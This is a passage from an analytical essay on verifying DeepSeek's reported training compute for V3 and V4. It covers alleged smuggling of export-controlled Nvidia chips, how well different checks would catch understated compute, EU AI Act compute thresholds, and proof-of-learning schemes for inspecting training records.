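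Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". The company did not publish the review, and it had an interest in the outcome because evidence of smuggling would strengthen the case for tighter limits on its sales. Its reply also covered only the chips DeepSeek had used, not whether DeepSeek owned others. If DeepSeek had some H100s but trained V3 and R1 on H800s, Nvidia, the official and Reuters' three sources could all be right.

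In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, and local media linked the case to the movement of advanced Nvidia chips from Singapore to DeepSeek. In June, Malaysia's trade ministry was investigating whether a Chinese company, which it did not name, had broken any local law by training language models on servers with Nvidia chips. Neither the Singapore case nor the Malaysian investigation had established which chips DeepSeek received.

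The House committee later obtained internal documents from Nvidia. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 28 January 2026 that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently on H800s (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He quoted an internal Nvidia report, according to which V3 "requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training".

The quoted words also appear in the abstract of DeepSeek's V3 report, so Nvidia's staff were probably copying a published number rather than confirming it independently. The letter doesn't mention any measurement by Nvidia. The documents show that Nvidia's engineers worked with DeepSeek and considered the figure an achievement worth reporting to their colleagues. Engineers who knew the hardware that well would probably have noticed an impossible number.

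Moolenaar's argument also depends on the figure being roughly true. He used it to show that Nvidia's help had let DeepSeek get near-leading performance from chips deliberately weakened under the export rules. If DeepSeek had secretly used many times more computing power, that help would have mattered much less.

### Blackwell chips and DeepSeek V4

In December 2025, The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* gives the number of chips as several thousand and the report's sources as six unnamed people.

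The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* describes the alleged method:

1. Suppliers shipped the chips legally to data centers in Southeast Asia.
2. Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them there.
3. Dealers took the servers apart and moved them through customs under false pretenses.
4. Workers reassembled them in Chinese data centers.

According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the dealers waited until server equipment developers had inspected the sites. If accurate, this also shows why Nvidia's own checks might miss smuggled chips. Nvidia called such reports far-fetched.

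Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quotes a senior Trump administration official who said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably at its data center in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the chips before releasing the model, but would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained them. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond.

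Technical evidence followed in November 2026. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published weights of models from four Chinese companies. Developers fill a new model with random numbers before training it. A GPU generates these numbers in many parallel threads, so the same starting settings give different numbers on chips with different thread counts. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the original values.

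DePue searched for the settings and thread counts that best reproduced those traces. Six models released since April 2026 matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. He confirmed the match on actual Blackwell chips for two of the six, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3. If DeepSeek tried to remove the traces, it did not remove all of them.

The method identifies the chip that generated a model's starting values, a step that takes very little computing compared with training. DePue thinks Blackwells probably also did the training but acknowledges that the fingerprint doesn't prove it. Owen (2026) points out in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that the fingerprint also can't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law. DePue ruled out an AMD chip for only one of the models.

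Location matters because of the rules on remote use. A Blackwell cluster in Inner Mongolia would be hard to explain legally, but DeepSeek could have created the same fingerprint on rented chips abroad. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that some American officials also feared a gap in the rules had let Chinese companies buy Blackwells through foreign subsidiaries. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. According to the Al Jazeera report *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026), the aim was to stop Chinese developers from using data centers there to get around the controls.

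The US government had not blacklisted DeepSeek by mid-2026. *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* (Morales, 2026) relays a report that officials had planned to add the company to the Commerce Department's main trade blacklist for supporting China's military and intelligence services. The White House reportedly held back to avoid a new dispute with China.

There is also evidence of smuggling on a much larger scale. In *No Red Flags*, another SemiAnalysis article, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. They point out that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they are shipped, so the gap suggests that the servers pass through other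 countries. Servers from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price that fits AI servers better than ordinary ones.

But the average price rose sharply only in 2026, and the public data doesn't identify the buyers. The data makes smuggling to DeepSeek more plausible, though it doesn't show that DeepSeek received any of these chips.

None of this is direct evidence about V3, which DeepSeek finished before Blackwell chips were widely available. The Hopper fingerprint in DeepSeek's earlier work fits its account of training on H800s, but it would probably fit H100s equally well, because the two chips have the same number of processing units. If DeepSeek did use smuggled chips for V4, as alleged, it was willing to break the export rules and had a strong motive to conceal hardware, which makes its silence about other chips in 2024 less reassuring.

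### What a fleet of 50,000 chips could do

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so 50,000 GPUs can supply 438 million GPU-hours. V3's reported 2.788 million would be 0.6 percent of that. This table makes the same comparison for smaller parts of the estimated fleet:

| Chips | GPU-hours in a year | V3's share | Time needed for V3's reported hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s (V3's cluster) | 18 million | 15.5% | 57 days |
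| 10,000 H800s | 88 million | 3.2% | 12 days |
| 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s | 175 million | 1.6% | 6 days |
| 50,000 Hopper chips | 438 million | 0.6% | 2.3 days |

The last row counts an H20 as equal to an H800. Adjusting for the H20's lower speed raises V3's share of the fleet's arithmetic to about 1.3 percent. The fleet was probably also smaller while V3 was training, since Nvidia produced most of its H20s during 2024 and DeepSeek was still waiting for some in January 2025.

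By its reported GPU-hours, DeepSeek used only 1 percent of a year's chip capacity to train its most important model. It also needed chips to run experiments, develop R1 and answer users, and High-Flyer needed them for trading. Patel and colleagues note that every AI company has many more GPUs than it commits to a single training run, partly because it is hard to bring them all together in one place. You would therefore expect a serious AI developer to have a large fleet whether its reported GPU-hours are true or false.

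Proof that DeepSeek had few chips would not confirm the figure either. With only its 2,048 H800s, DeepSeek would have had about 15 million GPU-hours left over in a year after the reported training run, and it could have used some of them to train V3 for longer.

The number of chips limits how much training DeepSeek could have hidden. The amount of training implied by the comparison with Llama 3.1 405B would have taken 10 to 13 months on the cluster used for V3, leaving almost no time for anything else. With 10,000 H800s in one place, DeepSeek could have finished the same training in 61 to 81 days.

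If SemiAnalysis is right about the H800s, DeepSeek had enough chips for a hidden run several times larger than the one it reported. It would still have needed the extra training text, and it would have had to connect far more chips than its engineers described. Chips at separate sites would have been much less useful for such a run.

H100s differ from H800s mainly in their links to other GPUs. If DeepSeek had secretly trained V3 on H100s, its statement about the chips would be false and the training probably illegal, but the reported GPU-hours could still be about right. Unreported training would change the GPU-hours much more.

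The chip fleet matters most when estimating DeepSeek's total spending. At DeepSeek's assumed rate of $2 per GPU-hour, renting 50,000 H800s for a year would cost $876 million, or 157 times the reported cost of V3. The estimated fleet also includes H20s, which would rent for less.

Even an exact count of the chips DeepSeek owned would not establish the maximum computing power available to it, because the company could also have rented GPUs in other countries.

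## How large a false claim each check could catch

A check on DeepSeek's figures is worth little if a false report would have passed it too. Inventing some false reports shows what each check can do. Suppose that DeepSeek's published figures concealed one of the following:

- DeepSeek trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion, so pretraining really took about 5.3 million GPU-hours.
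- DeepSeek used faster chips than the H800, or many more than 2,048.
- A large model that DeepSeek never disclosed wrote much of V3's training text.
- DeepSeek stated fewer GPU-hours than any H800 run could have taken.

This table shows whether each check would expose the false report:

| Check | Twice the text | Faster or more chips | Text from a hidden model | Impossibly low hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
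| Published weights | No | For some chip types | No | Only together with the arithmetic |
| Arithmetic and utilization | No | Only if the hours look too low for an H800 | No | Yes |
| Outside speed tests | No | Only if the hours look too low for an H800 | No | Yes |
| Benchmark scores | Not reliably | No | Not reliably | No |
| Count of DeepSeek's chips | Only if the fleet was tiny | Yes | Only if the fleet was tiny | No |

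### Twice as much text

If DeepSeek had reported half its true token count and half its true GPU-hours, the ratio between them would be unchanged, so the utilization, the step time and Nvidia's speed tests would all still fit the reported figures. Pretraining would actually have taken 108 days instead of the reported 54 and cost $10.7 million instead of $5.3 million.

Other developers' token counts can't show whether DeepSeek understated V3's, because a much higher count would also be plausible. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens a few months later. Outsiders also can't rebuild V3's training text and count the tokens, because DeepSeek disclosed too little about its sources. Stanford CRFM gave it no points for disclosing its main public datasets, its web crawler or its suppliers of licensed text.

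Benchmark scores rise with training compute, but too slowly to reveal a secret doubling. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, doubling the compute raises a model's ability by 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12, on a scale where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 apart. They estimated that better algorithms and data add 0.297 a year, so a secret doubling would look the same as training methods about five months ahead of the trend. On GPQA Diamond, Denain found a slope of 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute, which is 3.6 points for a doubling. By comparison, a single design change raised a coding score by 9.2 points in DeepSeek's own ablation experiments.

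### Different chips

If DeepSeek had used more H800s than it reported, training would have finished sooner and the reported GPU-hours would still be correct. Only the reported cluster size would be false, and outsiders would need purchase records or an inspection to find that out.

H100s would be almost as hard to detect, because they do arithmetic at the same speed as H800s. The best hint about which chip DeepSeek used is that V3 sends each token to at most four servers, a restriction that makes most sense on slow links. In its report on V4, V3's successor, DeepSeek (2026) says it removed that restriction and redesigned how it divides the model among chips. These changes could mean faster links or better software, so design choices are only indirect evidence of hardware.

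Throughput arithmetic would reveal much faster chips if the developer reported their hours as H800 hours. At the 8-bit speed Nvidia measured on the GB200, V3's pretraining would take about 1.02 million GPU-hours. If those were H800 hours, each GPU would have processed 4,020 tokens per second, 2.8 times Nvidia's best result on H100s. A careful developer could hide this by converting the hours to what an H800 would have needed, though DePue's fingerprint method might still reveal a Blackwell chip.

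### Text written by a hidden model

If a hidden model wrote part of the training text, V3's GPU-hours and token count could both be true. The missing compute would be in the other model. At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B would have needed this much compute to write half of V3's text:

2 × 405 billion parameters × 7.4 trillion tokens ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

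That is 1.8 times the compute of V3's pretraining, not counting any text the developer threw away or the training of the hidden model. None of the checks on V3's hours would reveal it. V3's scores might look too high for its compute, but better training methods have the same effect.

A reliable count of DeepSeek's chips would help somewhat in catching a false claim. If chips could generate text as efficiently as they trained V3, producing the text would have taken 4.3 million GPU-hours, or 88 days on V3's cluster of 2,048 chips. Real generation is less efficient, so a company with only that many chips would have struggled to do it. But a company could also buy the text from another company's service and need no chips of its own.

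### A floor but no ceiling

Stated hours can be so low that they contradict the chip's specifications. The minimum is the total arithmetic divided by the most an H800 can do in an hour:

(250 billion FLOP × 14.8 trillion tokens) ÷ (1,979 trillion FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 519,000 GPU-hours

This minimum assumes that every chip runs continuously at its full 8-bit speed. Leaving out the comparisons between tokens in attention lowers it to 461,000 GPU-hours, while running them at 16-bit speed, as DeepSeek says it did, raises it to about 580,000. An H800 run with V3's parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens therefore could not have taken less than about half a million GPU-hours, or $1 million at DeepSeek's price per GPU-hour.

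The floor on GPU hours is certain, but it catches only gross errors, since DeepSeek could have reported a quarter of its actual hours and stayed above it. Speed tests can catch smaller false claims, though with less certainty. If DeepSeek had claimed half its hours, or 1.33 million, each chip would have had to process about 3,090 tokens per second. That is 2.2 times Nvidia's best H100 result, and few engineers would have believed it. A claim of 2.2 million hours would have been harder to reject, because it would have required a speed only 32 percent above Nvidia's, and software updates alone sped up one older model by about as much in a year.

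Outsiders can't set a matching upper limit on the GPU-hours, because the hours rise with the amount of training text, which they can't verify. The dates give only a rough limit. V3's training text extends to July 2024, and DeepSeek released the model on 26 December. If pretraining began in August, 2,048 chips could have supplied at most 7.2 million GPU-hours by then, enough for 40 trillion tokens. But DeepSeek could have started earlier and added the newest text later, and 10,000 chips could have processed almost five times as much text in the same time.

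### False alarms and missed lies

A benchmark test of a compute claim uses only the model's scores and the compute its developer reports. If DeepSeek had secretly trained V3 on twice as much text as it reported, both would be the same as they are now. Any test strict enough to flag that twofold understatement would therefore also flag V3 if every reported number were true.

A higher alarm threshold flags fewer models but misses larger false claims. The naive capability test, which discounts an older model's compute for the time that has passed, predicted 5.5 to 7.3 times V3's reported compute when the older model was Llama 3.1 405B. V3 would pass if an alarm required an eightfold gap, but a developer with ordinary methods could then also pass while reporting only about an eighth of its true compute. With a twofold threshold, the Llama comparison would flag both V3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B,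 for which it predicts about four times the actual compute.

False alarms matter more when false reports are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 compute reports are false, and a test catches 80 percent of the false ones but also flags 20 percent of the true ones. It would flag 16 false reports and 196 true ones, so more than nine in ten flagged reports would be true. These rates are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones, because outsiders have no set of compute reports that they know to be true or false.

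Benchmark scores can easily mislead outsiders about how much compute a model's training took. DeepSeek's V4-Flash, the smaller of its two V4 models, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the six-operation rule. The base model of V3.2, an updated version of V3, took at least 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Yet in DeepSeek's tests, V4-Flash's base model scored higher on 17 of 24 benchmarks, tied on one and scored lower on six.

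### Compute in European law

These errors have legal consequences where rules depend on training compute. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so belongs in this group, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

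V3's pretraining used 3.3 to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if DeepSeek's token count is right, about a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. V3 would have stayed below the threshold even with twice the text, and would have needed 40 to 45 trillion tokens to cross it. The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, however, suggested 1.8 to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an official who trusted it would have put V3 over the threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

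*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Training compute can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips, the length of the run in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the utilization, which is the share of that peak speed achieved. For V3, 2,048 chips running for 4.68 million seconds at 39 percent of 989.5 trillion FLOP per second gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The architecture method, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, gives the same result.

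An outsider can't treat this agreement as confirmation, because V3's 39 percent utilization came from dividing the architecture estimate by the chips' peak speed. A developer can measure utilization directly, so it could use one method to check the other.

The guidelines also allow the six-operation rule to be used with a model's total parameters, but only if the model uses all of them for every token. Applying it by mistake to V3's 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times too much. Developers must count operations equally at every precision, so training in 8-bit does not lower the count. The guidelines allow an error of 30 percent either way.

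If DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours are accurate, they put V3 below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, whatever its token count. To reach the threshold in 2.664 million GPU-hours, the H800s would have had to average 53 percent of their 8-bit peak, compared with the 19 percent they averaged in training V3.

For models that may pose systemic risk, developers must include the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic text, even text they discard. The total excludes exploratory research, failed experiments and the training of a parent model used for distillation, so the argument over DeepSeek's missing research costs matters little for this threshold. In the hidden-model case, generating the text used to train V3 would add 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and bring V3's total to 9.3 × 10²⁴. If the developer had also discarded some text, amounting to 11 percent of everything the hidden model generated,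 the total would have passed 10²⁵.

The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk without proving that it crossed the threshold. Its *Article 52* page says it can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Its *Recital 111* page explains that this power is for models whose capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. Benchmarks are much better suited to this task than to proving that a model crossed the threshold, because officials can test what a model can do without inferring its compute from the results.

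*Annex XIII* of the EU AI Act (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) lists what the Commission must consider when deciding whether a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk, including the model's parameters, the size or quality of its training data and its training compute. Estimated cost, training time or energy use can be used to indicate compute instead of a direct count of operations. A figure like DeepSeek's $5.576 million, and the assumptions behind it, could therefore become evidence in that decision.

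Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information instead of relying on published reports. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. V3 and R1 came out before the duties began in August 2025, so DeepSeek has until August 2027 to make them comply.

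### What DeepSeek disclosed about later models

DeepSeek has since published less about its training costs. In its report on V3.2, DeepSeek (2025) describes about 944 billion tokens of further pretraining but gives no GPU-hours for it. At V3's rate, this training would have taken 170,000 GPU-hours. It probably took more, because the passages were 32 times as long as those in most of V3's pretraining. DeepSeek also says post-training took more than 10 percent as much compute as pretraining. If measured against V3's pretraining, that would be over 266,000 GPU-hours, more than 50 times the 5,000 it listed for V3's post-training. DeepSeek still uses the price of $2 per H800-hour, but only to estimate the cost of running the model.

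The V4 report describes pretraining in detail, including the number of layers, batch sizes and token count, but doesn't give the GPU-hours, number of chips or cost. Outsiders can estimate the FLOP from the architecture, but they can't compare the result with reported hours. V4-Pro, the larger model, has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, for an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At V3's training speed, that would take 7.9 million H800-hours and cost $16 million.

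V4-Pro's figure is 3 percent below the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The simple rule leaves out attention, post-training and the module that predicts an extra token. That module alone added about 4 percent to V3's arithmetic, so a full count would probably put V4-Pro above the threshold. DeepSeek also says it returned to earlier saved versions when V4's training became unstable, so the chips did some work that the token count doesn't include.

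DeepSeek doesn't explain the omission. If it trained V4 on Blackwell chips, as American officials allege, it would have had to name the hardware or misstate it in a cost table like V3's.

### Records that could support a claim

A developer could prove much more by keeping records for an inspector. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at intervals during training, along with a record of the text used in between. A check on a model like V3 could work as follows:

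1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the training text and of the random starting weights. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and publishes their hashes too.
3. Afterward, the inspector picks some intervals and reruns the training from one checkpoint to the next.
4. If the result doesn't match the saved checkpoint, the developer did something in that interval that the records leave out.

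V3's pretraining took roughly 235,000 steps of about 11 GPU-hours each. Rerunning 1,000 steps would cost around $23,000, or 0.4 percent of the original run's cost. To hide a second 14.8 trillion tokens, DeepSeek would have had to fit another 235,000 steps between the checkpoints. Rerunning almost any interval would expose the extra steps if they were spread evenly. Packing them into a few intervals would probably make the weights change unusually fast there, and Jia and colleagues advise inspectors to check the largest changes. The inspector would also have to confirm that the starting weights were random, since a developer could pass off a partly trained model as a new one.

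A rerun rarely matches the original training exactly, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The inspector therefore has to allow some difference. Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) that a cheat can use this allowance to forge a training record with less computation than the training required. Both teams worked with image classifiers, which are tiny compared with V3.

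Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested a stronger version on small language models in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). A model predicts text unusually well shortly after training on it, so an inspector can use its predictions to check whether it saw the text in the record. The researchers' tests caught the forgeries known at the time but could miss small amounts of undisclosed text. That is a serious gap when looking for a few harmful documents, but it matters less for a compute claim, where the hidden text would have to be enormous.

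V4's software could make forgery harder. DeepSeek wrote its main calculations to add numbers in a fixed order and give identical results down to the last bit. It did this mainly to find faults and keep training consistent, but an inspector with the same software and hardware could also demand an exact match. DeepSeek's system also logs every token V4 generates during reinforcement learning, so work can resume after an interruption. Such a log for R1-Zero would have provided the number that Epoch AI overestimated a hundredfold.

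Rerunning training steps can confirm the training text and the arithmetic, but not the GPU-hours. To check those, an inspector would need the electricity bills and the cluster's logs, which record which chips each job used and when. At 1.3 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour, a second 54 days of pretraining would have used another 3.5 million kilowatt-hours. A developer would find it harder to falsify a power company's meter readings than its own logs, but the readings can't show which model the chips were training.

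A visit to the data center could establish the type and number of chips there, but not whether there were others elsewhere. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would compare these snapshots with the developer's records to find undeclared training. The plan also requires governments to track where the chips are, since a developer could otherwise train on ones inspectors don't know about. Text from a hidden model would be even harder to detect, because the inspector would have to trace where the text came from.

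The V3 weights DeepSeek released are from the finished model. If the company kept the earlier checkpoints and the training text, it could still let an inspector rerun parts of the training. Without hashes published in advance, the inspector would also have to check that DeepSeek had not made up the records afterward.
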